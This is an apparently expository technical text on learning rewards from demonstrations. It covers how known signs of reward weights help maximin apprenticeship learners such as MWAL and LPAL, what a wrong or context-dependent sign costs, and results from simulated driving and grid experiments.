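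The cosine between two rewards' weights determines how often they rank two behaviours the same way, if the gap between the behaviours' feature expectations is equally likely to point in any direction. Two rewards at an angle of θ degrees then rank the behaviours differently with probability θ/180. With two features, equal weights are on average 22.5 degrees from the true ones, so they rank the pair correctly 87.5% of the time. With very many features, the angle is close to 37 degrees and they are right about 79% of the time. A learner with no information about the weights would be right half the time. These calculations don't show how well equal weights predict real people's choices, which is an empirical question.

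### Comparisons that signs settle

Monotonicity alone gives no weights and so no angles, but it does settle which of two behaviours is better when one dominates the other, meaning it is better on every feature. If the reward depends only on the feature totals, the features vary independently and ties never occur, each behaviour is better on all k features with probability 1/2^k. One of them then dominates the other with probability 2^(1−k), which is 1/2 for two features, 1/4 for three and 1/512 for ten.

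How often known signs settle a comparison depends heavily on the correlation between features. If the gaps on two features follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, one behaviour dominates the other with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. This is 2/3 for a correlation of 0.5 and 1/3 for a correlation of −0.5. Speed and safety are probably negatively correlated, since faster driving tends to mean more crashes. If a learner has already discarded every dominated behaviour, dominance settles none of the remaining comparisons.

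Assuming a linear reward doesn't help settle a pair of behaviours considered on its own. If each behaviour is better on at least one feature, some non-negative weights favour the first and others favour the second, so known signs settle exactly the pairs that dominance settles. Linearity helps only by letting one comparison settle others. For example, someone who prefers 5 more units of speed to 2 more units of safety must also prefer 10 more units of speed to 4 more of safety if their reward is linear, but not necessarily if it is only monotonic.

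### The gain a learner can guarantee

The game value v* is the demonstrator's smallest regret over all permitted rewards, so it is zero if even one of those rewards makes the demonstrator optimal, no matter how unlikely that reward is.

If the designer doesn't know a feature's sign and includes both the feature and its negation, putting half the weight on each gives a reward of zero everywhere, so v* = 0. Syed proves that the learner must then match the demonstrator on that feature. Because v* cannot be negative, a maximin policy does at least as well as the demonstrator on every feature, and any gain on the feature would be an equal loss on its negation.

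With twenty features, leaving one sign unknown raises the share of permitted weight directions from about one millionth to two millionths, but it reduces the guaranteed gain to zero.

The learner can still do better than the demonstrator in practice. In the example with policies A, B and C, the gains on speed and safety are (2, 1) for A, (4, −2) for B and (−1, 2) for C. If the sign of safety is unknown, the learner can follow A two thirds of the time and B one third, which gains 2.67 on speed and leaves safety unchanged. If the sign of speed is unknown, following A one third of the time and C two thirds gains 1.67 on safety and leaves speed unchanged. In both cases the guarantee is zero only because the true reward might put zero weight on the feature the learner improves.

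The same example shows how much gain a learner can still miss when it knows both signs. Suppose the speed weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, with the rest on safety. A learner that knew the exact weight could always choose the best policy and would gain about 2.03 over the demonstrator on average. Knowing only the signs, it can use the maximin mixture, which guarantees a gain of 1.25 whatever the weight is, or about 60% of that average. Policy A, the best choice for equal weights, gains 1.5 on average, or about 74%, but guarantees only 1.

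### How the choice of units changes the answer

Some of these quantities don't depend on the features' units. Changing units never makes a positive weight negative, so the share 1/2^k stays the same if one again treats all directions as equally likely in the new units. Dominance also stays the same. So does whether v* is positive, because that depends only on whether some policy is better than the demonstrator on every feature.

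The size of v* and the policy that reaches it depend on the units. Doubling the speed numbers in the previous section made the maximin mixture more cautious. More generally, suppose the designer multiplies every speed number by c. If c is at least 1/2, the mixture that equalises the two gains follows A with probability (c + 2)/(3c + 1) and C otherwise. If c is below 1/2, it combines A with B. The table gives the gains in the original units.

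| Speed multiplied by | Maximin policy | Gain on speed | Gain on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | about 2/3 A, 1/3 B | 2.67 | 0 |
| 1/2 | A | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/4 A, 1/4 C | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4/7 A, 3/7 C | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| 3.6 (metres per second to km/h) | 0.47 A, 0.53 C | 0.42 | 1.53 |
| Very large | about 1/3 A, 2/3 C | 0 | 1.67 |

The first and last rows are the policies that the learner would choose if it did not know the sign of safety or of speed. Every efficient compromise that is at least as good as the demonstrator on both features lies between them, and the designer can make the learner choose any of these by changing the units of speed. Choosing units therefore means choosing an exchange rate between safety and speed, which knowing the signs was supposed to make unnecessary.

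Guessing equal weights has the same problem. If the speed numbers double, B gains (8, −2) and A gains (4, 1), so a learner using equal weights now prefers B to A and drives faster. The maximin learner drives more slowly after the same change.

When v* = 0, the maximin policies are those that are no worse than the demonstrator on any feature, so this set does not depend on the units. Units can still affect how the learner chooses among these policies.

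When v* is positive, lexicographic maximin policies still remain lexicographic maximin after changes that affect all the features tied for the smallest gain in the same way and keep the other gains larger. For gains of (1, 1, 3), the designer can multiply the third feature by any factor above 1/3, or multiply the first two by the same positive factor below 3.

Syed proves this by contradiction. If another policy had a larger minimum gain in the new units, it would have to beat the lexicographic policy on all the tied features, in the old units too. Mixing a tiny amount of it into the lexicographic policy would then raise all the tied gains and leave the others above them, so the minimum gain would rise. But a lexicographic maximin policy already makes the minimum gain as large as possible.

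### How many ratings the signs save

A designer can also collect ratings that state the exact reward of some behaviours. Each rating gives one linear equation for the weights, so without known signs the learner generally needs k ratings for k features. With known signs it may need fewer, because it can reject solutions that have a negative weight.

Donoho and Tanner (2008), in *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications*, calculated how many ratings are enough to determine the weights when their signs are known, the behaviours are random and the feature values are symmetric around zero. These conditions hold, for instance, if each rating measures how much better one random behaviour is than another and the features are independent. Let n be the number of ratings, fewer than the k weights, and let s be the number of nonzero weights. The probability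 that only the true weights fit both the ratings and the signs equals the probability of getting at least k − n heads in k − s − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

With 20 features, of which 4 matter, there are 15 tosses. Eight ratings are enough with a probability of 1.8%, twelve with 50% and sixteen with 98.2%. The change from almost certain failure to almost certain success happens around

n ≈ (k + s)/2

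If all 20 weights are positive, this formula gives 20 and the signs save nothing, because positive weights can all move a little in any direction without changing sign. With fewer than 20 ratings, some such movement leaves every rating unchanged. A zero weight can move only upwards, which rules out some of these movements, so the saving comes from features with zero weight.

*Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) explains the threshold using the statistical dimension, which extends the idea of dimension to cones. A cone's statistical dimension is the average squared distance from the origin to the point in the cone nearest a random vector of independent standard normal numbers. For the cone of non-negative weights, the nearest point is the same vector with its negative numbers replaced by zero. This replacement removes half of the squared length on average, so k non-negative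 weights have a statistical dimension of k/2.

The number of ratings needed to recover the weights depends on a related cone, the set of directions in which the true weights can move without breaking a sign constraint. Each of the s positive weights can move both ways and adds 1 to the number needed, while each of the k − s zero weights can move only one way and adds 1/2. The total is (k + s)/2, which agrees with Donoho and Tanner's threshold. For ratings with random normal features, Amelunxen and colleagues prove that recovery switches from failure to success around this number, over a range whose width grows only with √k. So although twenty signs may shrink the share of possible weight directions by a factor of a million, in this setting they reduce the number of ratings needed by at most about half.

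### Sign-constrained regression with noisy ratings

Real ratings contain errors, so a learner would normally use regression, choosing the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. Requiring that no weight be negative gives non-negative least squares. In the simplest case, this constraint again halves the error. Suppose that there are k uncorrelated, equally scaled features and n ratings, with k no larger than n, and that the ratings are pure noise with variance 1. The correct predictions are then all zero, but ordinary regression still finds non-zero weights, and its predictions have an average squared error of k/n. The constraint sets about half of the weights to zero and reduces this error to k/(2n). With 20 features and 100 ratings, the error falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

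An error that still grows in proportion to k is a problem if there are many features. The usual remedy is the lasso, which adds a penalty on the total size of the weights, but someone must choose the penalty's strength. Slawski and Hein (2012), in *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models*, prove that signs alone can work nearly as well for some kinds of features. The weakest requirement is that the rated behaviours can be combined, using positive or negative multipliers, so that every feature has a positive total. If this requirement fails, and there are more features than ratings with values in general position, the signs are useless because non-negative weights can fit any ratings perfectly, including pure noise.

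For normally distributed features with mean zero, failure is almost certain once there are clearly more than twice as many features as ratings. With 100 ratings and 230 features, the probability of failure is at least 98.9% by Slawski and Hein's bound. This is consistent with the threshold above, which requires at least k/2 ratings when s = 0.

To get useful error bounds, the features must meet a stronger condition. One scales each feature so that its average square over the rated behaviours is 1 and then looks at

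τ² = the smallest average square of any weighted average of the features, with non-negative weights that sum to 1

If τ² stays well above zero as the number of features grows, the effects of large non-negative weights can't cancel out. Large weights then produce large predictions, which fit the ratings badly, so fitting the ratings limits the total weight. Slawski and Hein call this self-regularization and show that it works much like a penalty on the squared sum of the weights. For k uncorrelated features, τ² is only 1/k, because averaging many of them cancels most of their variation. If every pair of features has an average product of ρ, τ² is ρ + (1 − ρ)/k, which stays above ρ however many features there are.

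With only two features, τ² is (1 + ρ)/2. If fast drivers crash more, in proportion to their speed, then reversing the sign of collisions to make its weight non-negative puts ρ close to −1 and τ² close to zero. The constraint then allows a large reward for speed and a large penalty for collisions, which nearly cancel in the ratings. If speed and a second desirable feature rise together instead, the combinations that cancel need one negative weight, so the constraint excludes them. Slawski and Hein's first bound on the extra prediction error contains a factor of 1/τ², so it is 15 times as large for ρ = −0.9 (τ² = 0.05) as for ρ = 0.5 (τ² = 0.75).

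Meinshausen (2012), in *Sign-constrained least squares estimation for high-dimensional regression*, independently arrived at the same condition and describes what it means when some weights are known to be positive and others negative. The condition holds if the average product of any two features is positive when their weights have the same sign and negative when their weights have opposite signs, with all these averages bounded away from zero. The features' means need not be subtracted first, so features that are always positive and whose weights have the same sign can qualify even if they vary independently.

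The second ingredient is a requirement from the theory of the lasso, that the features with non-zero weights are not too easy to imitate with the others. Under both conditions, Meinshausen bounds the sum of the absolute errors in the weights by

K (5/ν + 4/√φ) sσ/√n

Here ν is a lower bound on τ², φ measures how hard the relevant features are to imitate, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and K grows very slowly with the number of features. For a failure probability of 5%, K is 3.4 with 20 features and 4.6 with 2,000. The theorem also requires every non-zero weight to exceed Kσ/√(nφ), since very small weights are hard to tell from noise. Slawski and Hein get a bound on the weights without this minimum, though with larger constants.

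Known signs can remove a lot of uncertainty when the features suit them, as in Meinshausen's main application. In a water or data network, losses at internal nodes cause measurable losses at the outer nodes. The unknown losses can't be negative, and a loss at one node never reduces the loss measured at another. In one simulated network with 78 internal nodes and 22 measurements, non-negative least squares correctly located the two nodes that caused losses. By the earlier formula, about 40 measurements would be needed if the features were symmetric around zero. Across 1,000 simulated scenarios, also limiting the total size of the weights generally made the method worse at finding the faulty nodes.

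The condition on τ² is a less natural fit for rewards. If the ratings include an unknown constant, fitting it amounts to subtracting each feature's mean, so the condition depends on whether desirable features rise and fall together. The same holds if the data are choices between pairs of behaviours, because only differences in the features count. *Oracle inequalities for sign constrained generalized linear models* (Koike and Tanoue, 2017) extends the results to logistic regression, a standard model of such choices, and also requires the condition.

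With many features, known signs should in theory help most when behaviours that are better on one feature tend to be better on the others. In these cases, dominance alone also settles more of the comparisons. When features conflict, as when speed competes with safety, the designer needs either some other knowledge about the trade-off or few features and plenty of ratings, in which case ordinary regression can find the weights without the signs. The designer can check which case applies before collecting any ratings, because τ² depends only on the features of the behaviours and takes about as much computation as the regression.

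## What happens when a sign is wrong or changes with the situation

Everything a learner gains from known signs depends on the designer getting them right. The cost of a mistake comes from the same sum that produces the guarantee. If g_i is the learner's gain over the demonstrator on feature i, then

V(π) − V(π_E) = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_kg_k

### How much a wrong sign costs

If the designer assumes that feature j is desirable but its true weight is −c, the learner tries to raise feature j, and every unit it gains lowers the reward by c. A feature between −1 and 1 has a discounted total between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so the learner can raise that total by up to 2/(1 − γ) and lose up to 2c/(1 − γ) in value. For γ = 0.9, the maximum loss is 20c. The maximum is smaller for features with a narrower range. The speed feature in the driving simulator runs only from 1/2 to 1, so a wrong sign on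 speed lowers the value by at most 5c.

If the other signs are right and the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, the learner is still sure of

V(π) − V(π_E) ≥ (1 − c)v* − 2c/(1 − γ)

A large v* does not protect against the error. It raises the gains on the correctly signed features, but it also forces the learner to gain at least v* on feature j, and so to lose at least cv* there.

In the example with policies A, B and C, the maximin mixture gains 1.25 on both speed and safety. If the true weights are −0.7 for speed and 0.3 for safety, its change in value is −0.7 × 1.25 + 0.3 × 1.25 = −0.5, instead of the gain of 1.25 the designer expected. With the right signs, the learner would have chosen C, which is slower and safer than the demonstrator and gains 1.3 in value.

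When a policy gains equally on all features, as this mixture does, it performs worse than the demonstrator only if the wrongly signed features carry more than half of the total weight. Policy A gains twice as much on speed as on safety, so it performs worse than the demonstrator if speed is undesirable and carries more than a third of the weight.

Syed's guarantee for MWAL technically still holds when a sign is wrong, because it includes a term for rewards that no permitted weights can reproduce. If the features can take their extreme values independently, one wrong sign of size c means that even the best permitted weights miss the reward by 2c in some state. This lowers the guaranteed gain by up to 4c/(1 − γ), twice the loss from the direct calculation above. Feature matching avoids this loss because its bound holds for weights of either sign.

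### Why demonstrations do not reveal the mistake

A positive v* means that no permitted weights make the demonstrator optimal. This can happen because an assumed sign is wrong, but it can also happen when the signs are right and the demonstrator drives badly. The table shows what the learner would infer from the example under each possible assumption.

| Assumed signs | v* | Maximin policy | Change in speed | Change in safety |
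|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed good, safety good | 1.25 | 3/4 A, 1/4 C | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Speed good, safety bad | 2 | B | +4 | −2 |
| Speed bad, safety good | 1 | C | −1 | +2 |
| Speed bad, safety bad | 0 | Copy the demonstrator | 0 | 0 |

Under three of the four assumptions, the learner believes it can beat the demonstrator, and each of the three would lead it to change the behaviour in a different direction. The size of v* does not help to choose between the assumptions. It is largest for someone who enjoys danger, and in the previous example it was larger for the wrong assumption (1.25) than for the right one (1).

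Choosing the signs that best explain the demonstrator doesn't work either, because the demonstrator is optimal only if the weights on speed and safety are both negative. With weights of −1/2 on each, for instance, the demonstrator earns −3.5, C earns −4, B earns −4.5 and A earns −5. A designer would probably prefer to believe that the demonstrator makes mistakes, but would have to base that belief on something other than the recordings.

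A v* of zero does not confirm the signs. If the demonstrator follows B, the fastest policy, v* is zero whether safety is good or bad, because B is optimal for someone who cares only about speed.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills and biases. For every planner p they define an opposite planner −p, which does with a reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. It follows that

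(−p)(−R) = p(R)

So a skilled driver who likes speed behaves exactly like a driver who dislikes speed and always plans as badly as possible. Observing them in more situations won't help tell them apart, because the equation holds in every environment.

A preference for simple explanations would not help the learner reject the second one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes only a few extra instructions, so the two explanations are about equally simple. They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that it cannot deduce from observations. A sign constraint is one example, because the designer specifies in advance whether the driver likes speed.

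An assumption about the planner can partly replace a sign constraint. Many methods assume that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with unlimited data this model leads to a reward with the right optimal policies even if the demonstrator isn't exactly Boltzmann-rational, as long as it takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. That condition rules out the opposite planner, which would take the best actions least often. By contrast, the assumption that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal is not robust to any deviation.

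However, models of this kind are fragile in other ways. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, the usual models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about how actions lead to new states.

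Another of their theorems shows that, in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, two rewards that rank policies in nearly opposite ways can produce almost identical behaviour. For example, a Boltzmann-rational driver whose reward is the same in every state apart from a tiny preference for speed acts almost at random, and so does one with a tiny dislike of speed. A small error in the observed behaviour is therefore enough to reverse the inferred sign. The slightly positive collision weight that Abbeel and Ng found for their middle-lane driver may be a case of this, though their method did not use a Boltzmann model.

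Correct sign constraints would exclude such opposite pairs, which might make inference more stable. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but they add that one must make sure the true reward is still included. Their theorems assume that it is, so they don't cover a learner with a wrong sign.

MWAL and LPAL avoid the fragility of behaviour models because they use only the demonstrator's feature totals and make no assumption about how the demonstrator plans. One of Syed and Schapire's simulated drivers drives slowly, tries to hit other cars and leaves the road on purpose. From this driver's recordings, their learner learned to avoid hitting cars and leaving the road. This is a great improvement if the driver is bad at driving, but it would be close to the worst possible result for a stunt driver paid to hit cars, whose recordings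 would look the same.

### Entering a doubtful feature with both signs

A designer who doubts a sign can abstain by including both the feature and its negation, which forces the learner to match the demonstrator on that feature. If the designer abstains on speed in the example, the learner's best choice is the mixture of one third A and two thirds C. This mixture gains 1.67 on safety, which raises the reward by 0.3 × 1.67 = 0.5 whether the weight on speed is 0.7 or −0.7. The maximin mixture under the sign constraint gains 1.25 if the sign is right and loses 0.5 if it is wrong. Trusting the sign therefore has a higher expected gain if the probability that it is right exceeds 57%, but a designer who wants to be sure of improving on the demonstrator has to abstain.

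Since abstaining makes v* zero, the learner's actual improvement depends entirely on how it breaks ties. LPAL may copy the demonstrator, while a lexicographic maximin policy, with sorted gains of (0, 0, 1.67), improves safety.

MWAL falls slightly short of this if it runs for long enough. Since safety keeps improving, its weight shrinks until it is tiny compared with the swings in weight between speed and its negation. The algorithm then plays C until speed has slightly more weight than its negation, plays B once, and starts again. It plays C four times for every B and almost never plays A. This still matches the demonstrator's speed, but the gain on safety is only 1.2, worth 0.36. Syed found the same failure in his family of games.

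Leaving a feature's sign unspecified also preserves the demonstrator's faults. If the designer of the driving simulator had included collisions with both signs, the learner would have had to hit as many cars as the fast driver did.

### Being fairly sure of a sign

A designer who is unsure of a sign can assign it a probability instead of fully trusting it or ignoring it. Skalse and Abate consider a set of likely rewards that contains the true one with probability 1 − δ. A method that works for every reward in the set, and looks for its answer there, works with probability at least 1 − δ. For signs, the probability that the set contains the true reward falls quickly as the number of features grows. If a designer is 95% sure of each sign, independently, the probability that all of them are right is 86% for three signs and 36% for twenty.

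*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* presents BROIL, a method that starts from a probability distribution over rewards and looks for a policy that balances average return against conditional value at risk, the average result over a chosen share of the worst cases. One version measures the result relative to the demonstrator's. A linear program finds the best policy, whereas optimising the simpler value at risk, the threshold at which those worst cases begin, is computationally intractable in general.

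A later paper on the same approach, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), describes this as a soft form of abstention. The learner hedges by imitating the demonstrator when it is uncertain whether something is good or bad, and can do better than the demonstrator when it is confident.

To see where the switch happens, suppose the weight on speed is −0.7 with probability q and 0.7 otherwise, the weight on safety is 0.3, and the learner judges each policy by its average gain over the worst 10% of cases.

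| Probability that the sign of speed is wrong | Chosen policy | Gain if the sign is right | Gain if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.3% | 1/3 A, 2/3 C (same as abstaining) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.8% to 4.3% | A | 1.7 | −1.1 |
| Below 1.8% | B | 2.2 | −3.4 |

So a designer who is 95% sure that speed is desirable gets the same policy as one who has no idea. A learner that maximises the plain average is much less cautious, following B until the probability of a wrong sign reaches 18%, then A until 43%, and C beyond that. The policy therefore depends as much on the chosen level of caution as on the probability, and neither comes from the maximin argument.

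A learner that calculates the probabilities from demonstrations needs a model of how the demonstrator behaves, so it inherits the problems described above. The probabilities can also come from human rankings of the demonstrations. According to the 2021 paper, rankings allow the learner to infer rewards quickly even from poor demonstrations. A person's preference between two drives gives some evidence about the sign of the weight on speed, even if both drives were poor.

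### Signs that depend on the situation

Sometimes the correct sign of a feature's weight depends on the situation. Suppose each unit of speed adds 1 to the reward on motorways and subtracts 1 near schools. A demonstrator with speed totals of 8 on motorways and 2 near schools earns 8 − 2 = 6. A learner with totals of 7 and 5 earns 7 − 5 = 2. The learner's overall speed is higher, 12 against 10, so a reward with a single positive weight on total speed ranks it above the demonstrator.

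In general, let w_m and w_s be the weights on speed on motorways and near schools, and let g_m and g_s be the learner's gains there. The change in value is

w_m g_m + w_s g_s = ½(w_m + w_s)(g_m + g_s) + ½(w_m − w_s)(g_m − g_s)

A learner with a single speed feature can observe only the factor g_m + g_s, the gain in total speed. In the example, the weights cancel, so the first term is zero and the whole change of −4 comes from the second term, which depends on where the learner drives fast.

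The second term can do harm even when the sign never changes. If speed is worth 1 on motorways and only 0.1 near schools, the same learner loses 1 in reward on motorways and gains 0.3 near schools. Its reward falls by 0.7 overall, even though speed is desirable everywhere and its total speed went up.

Abstaining on total speed doesn't solve this problem, because the learner then only has to match the total. It could drive at 5 on motorways and 5 near schools, which matches the demonstrator's total of 10 but has a value of 0.

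The designer can instead split the feature by context. One new feature equals the car's speed on motorways, the other equals its speed near schools, and each is zero elsewhere. If the first has a positive sign and the second a negative sign, the learner with totals of 7 and 5 does worse than the demonstrator by 1 on the first feature and 3 on the second, so it would be rejected. A learner with totals of 9 and 1 does better than the demonstrator by 1 on each.

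This requires the designer to know where the sign changes, to be able to detect those places, and to know the sign in each. Where the designer knows the context but not the sign, as perhaps on country roads, they can include a third speed feature with both signs, and the learner will then match the demonstrator's total speed there. If the designer mislabels a road, the learner again incurs the loss from a wrong sign, but only for the time it spends on that road.

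Splitting also has drawbacks. Three features split across two contexts become six, and if the features vary independently, the chance that dominance can rank two random behaviours falls from 1/4 to 1/32. Splitting a feature into parts with the same sign can never increase v*, because any policy that gains at least v* on each part gains at least v* on the whole feature.

Totals can also encourage a learner to take detours if it can choose its route. If the lowest speed counts as 1/2, as in the simulator, a car adds to its motorway total whenever it is on a motorway, however slowly it drives. To prevent such detours, the designer can add a feature that equals 1 on motorways and 0 elsewhere, with both signs, which makes the learner spend as much time on motorways as the demonstrator.

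Another approach is to ask why the sign changes. Speed saves time everywhere, but near schools it also endangers children. Suppose the reward is 1 for each unit of speed minus 2 for each unit of danger, where danger equals speed near schools and is zero on motorways. This gives the same values as before, 10 − 2 × 2 = 6 for the demonstrator and 12 − 2 × 5 = 2 for the learner, but the signs of both weights are now fixed. The designer only has to claim that speed is no better near schools than on motorways, which is weaker than claiming that it is bad there on balance. The weaker claim leaves the learner less freedom. The learner can be sure of an improvement only if its total speed near schools does not exceed the demonstrator's and it makes up on motorways for any speed it gives up near schools.

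Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, take a similar view but try to learn the effect of context instead of having the designer specify it. In their kitchen example, a robot arm should keep away from a hot stove but can pass over a cold one. They argue that the person's preference for safety stays the same and that heat only changes how much the distance to the stove matters. Their method learns a calibrated version of each feature, which adjusts the feature's value based on the full state. The reward is a weighted sum of these calibrated features.

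To train a calibrated feature, the robot shows a person two situations and asks in which one it respects that single feature better. The person can also answer that they are equal, for instance because the stove is off in both. The method requires features that people can understand, and someone has to decide which features depend on context. But nobody has to list which parts of the situation matter, since the method learns that from the answers.

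In three simulated tasks with a robot arm, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues used 100 of these questions to calibrate a single feature, or 300 to calibrate three. They then learned new rewards from ordinary comparisons and compared the results with those of a method that learns a shared representation from many tasks. Their method was up to 15% more accurate when only 5 to 10 comparisons were available, though the advantage was smaller when all three features depended on context. The test favoured their method because the simulated users' true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, which is the form the method assumes.

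They also asked 12 people to teach the robot how far to stay from a person and from a stove. The participants rated the calibrated features above the originals after as few as 25 questions, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100. For the distance to a person, six participants shared a general pattern, while the other six described five variations of it. A designer who splits features by context the same way for all users would therefore get some users' preferences wrong.

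The method had trouble learning that a feature doesn't matter. In the simulations, the calibrated distance to the stove still varied somewhat when the stove was off. This is less serious than a wrong sign, but the learner may still give up something useful to stay away from a cold stove. Since a higher calibrated value means the robot respects the feature better, a designer could reasonably require its weight to be non-negative. People's answers to the questions would then determine the feature's direction in each context.

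### Features with an ideal level

Some features are good up to a point and bad beyond it. Following the next car too closely risks a crash, while staying too far back holds up traffic. If the designer knows the ideal level x̂, they can replace the feature x with −|x − x̂|, for which more is always better.

The learner has to compute this distance at every moment and then add up the distances. A car that alternates between 80 and 120 km/h averages 100, but it is always 20 km/h away from 100.

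A wrong ideal does less damage than a wrong sign, which can cause an error as large as the feature's whole range. If the true ideal differs from the designer's assumed ideal x̂ by e, the learner misjudges every distance by at most e. A learner that is on average at least as close to x̂ as the demonstrator can then be at most 2e further from the true ideal per step on average, so it loses at most 2ce/(1 − γ) for a weight of c. For example, if the true ideal is 100 km/h and the designer assumes 105, a learner at 110 looks as good as a demonstrator at 100 but is 10 km/h further from the true ideal.

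Sometimes the designer knows only a range, for example that the ideal speed on a certain road is between 90 and 110 km/h. Two features then have known signs, the shortfall below 90 and the excess above 110, both undesirable. Neither feature distinguishes between speeds from 90 to 110, which makes the formula miss the true reward by at most 20 times the weight.

If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, the designer doesn't need to know the ideal x* at all, because

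−(x − x*)² = −x² + 2x*x − (x*)²

A reward that penalizes the squared distance between speed x and an ideal speed is linear in x and x², plus a constant. If the ideal is positive, the weight on x is positive and the weight on x² is negative. A learner that relies on these signs must have at least the demonstrator's average speed and at most the demonstrator's average squared speed. If the demonstrator alternates between 80 and 120 km/h, a steady 101 km/h meets both requirements, with an average square of 10,201 against 10,400, so it earns a higher reward for every positive ideal. If the demonstrator already drives at a steady speed, the learner can only match it, because a higher average or any variation would raise the average square.

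## Experiments with simulated demonstrators

With a programmed demonstrator, researchers can measure exactly what a learner gains, because they wrote the reward and can use it to score both the demonstrator and the learner. They usually wrote the features too, so the assumed signs are correct by construction. These experiments can show how much correct signs help a learner, but not how often a designer would get the signs right.

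### A fast driver and a bad driver

Syed and Schapire ran both MWAL and feature matching on their simulated highway. They gave both algorithms demonstrations from a "fast" driver, who keeps to the top speed and ignores other cars, and a "bad" driver, who keeps to the lowest speed and tries to hit cars and leave the road. They also ran MWAL once without any demonstrator.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
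|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching, from "fast" | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from "fast" | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Bad" demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching, from "bad" | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from "bad" | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Feature matching reproduced both drivers, including their collision rates. MWAL outperformed the bad driver on all three features, so the game value v* was positive here. Syed describes the result as a conservative policy that effectively ignores the demonstrator.

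For the fast driver v* is zero, so MWAL could improve on the demonstrations only by breaking ties. It more than halved the collisions but didn't slow down to avoid the rest because, as Syed explains, all the true weight might be on speed. As a result, it still crashed every two seconds, whereas MWAL without any demonstrations never crashed.

Slowing down is better only if the weight on collisions is more than ten times the weight on speed. Suppose the simulator runs at ten steps per second and each collision lasts one step. The learner is then in contact with another car 5% of the time, which worsens the collision feature by 0.025 per step. Dropping from fast to medium worsens the speed feature by 0.25 per step. Most people would probably weight collisions that heavily, but a sign constraint cannot express this.

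### Random true weights

In the 2008 driving test, Syed and colleagues used three demonstrators, each optimal for one feature. The "fast" driver also drives on the grass, unlike the one from 2007. The last three columns give each policy's average value over 10,000 random draws of the true weights.

| Demonstrator | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second | Demonstrator's value | LPAL's value | MWAL's value |
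|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" | Fast | 1.1 | 10 | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| "Avoid" | Slow | 0 | 10 | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| "Road" | Slow | 1.1 | 0 | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both algorithms beat every demonstrator, but LPAL's improvement was only 28% to 39% of MWAL's. When Syed and colleagues instead put all the true weight on the feature for which the demonstrator was optimal, both algorithms earned exactly as much as the demonstrator, which was the maximum possible.

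The averages are too high for weights that sum to 1. With γ = 0.9, the speed total cannot exceed 10 and the other two totals cannot exceed 5 each, so random weights that sum to 1 would give an average of at most 6.67. The averages make sense if each weight was drawn independently between 0 and 1, which raises the maximum average to 10. A car that drives at medium speed and never touches another car or the grass then earns (7.5 + 5 + 5)/2 = 8.75 on average.

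This is almost exactly what MWAL earned when trained on the "avoid" driver's demonstrations. That driver never hits anyone, so a maximin policy must not either, and in the 2007 test medium was the fastest speed at which a policy could avoid every collision. MWAL therefore seems to have found the best collision-free policy, which is also the lexicographic maximin policy. This gives some support to Syed's guess that MWAL beats LPAL because it breaks ties well.

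All 10,000 draws gave non-negative weights, so the learner's signs were right every time. The "road" driver's value of 7.49 is very close to the 7.5 of a slow driver who makes no mistakes, presumably because discounting puts about two thirds of the weight on the first ten steps, before the car has met much traffic. MWAL's improvement of 2.25 must then come almost entirely from driving faster. This suggests that if the learner had the sign for speed wrong, and the driver disliked speed as much as these random drivers like it, the same policy would lose about 2.25.

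### Running times on grids

The 2008 paper also compared the algorithms' speed on square grids divided into regions, with one feature per region. Every move had a 30% chance of ending in a random cell. The true reward had random weights on a few regions, and the demonstrator followed an optimal policy. The table gives the average time in seconds, over ten trials, that each algorithm took to reach 95% of the demonstrator's value. MWAL appears twice because Syed and colleagues ran it with two standard planning methods, value iteration and policy iteration.

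| Grid | Regions | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 64 × 64 | 64 | 114 | 85 | 3,652 | 31 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61 | 35 | 792 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11 |

LPAL is only about three times as fast as ordinary MWAL on the largest grid, but more than a hundred times as fast when every cell is its own region. Syed and colleagues think the extra constraints that come with more features may make the linear program easier to solve. They suspect MWAL-Dual is slow because it calls the linear-programming solver in every round.

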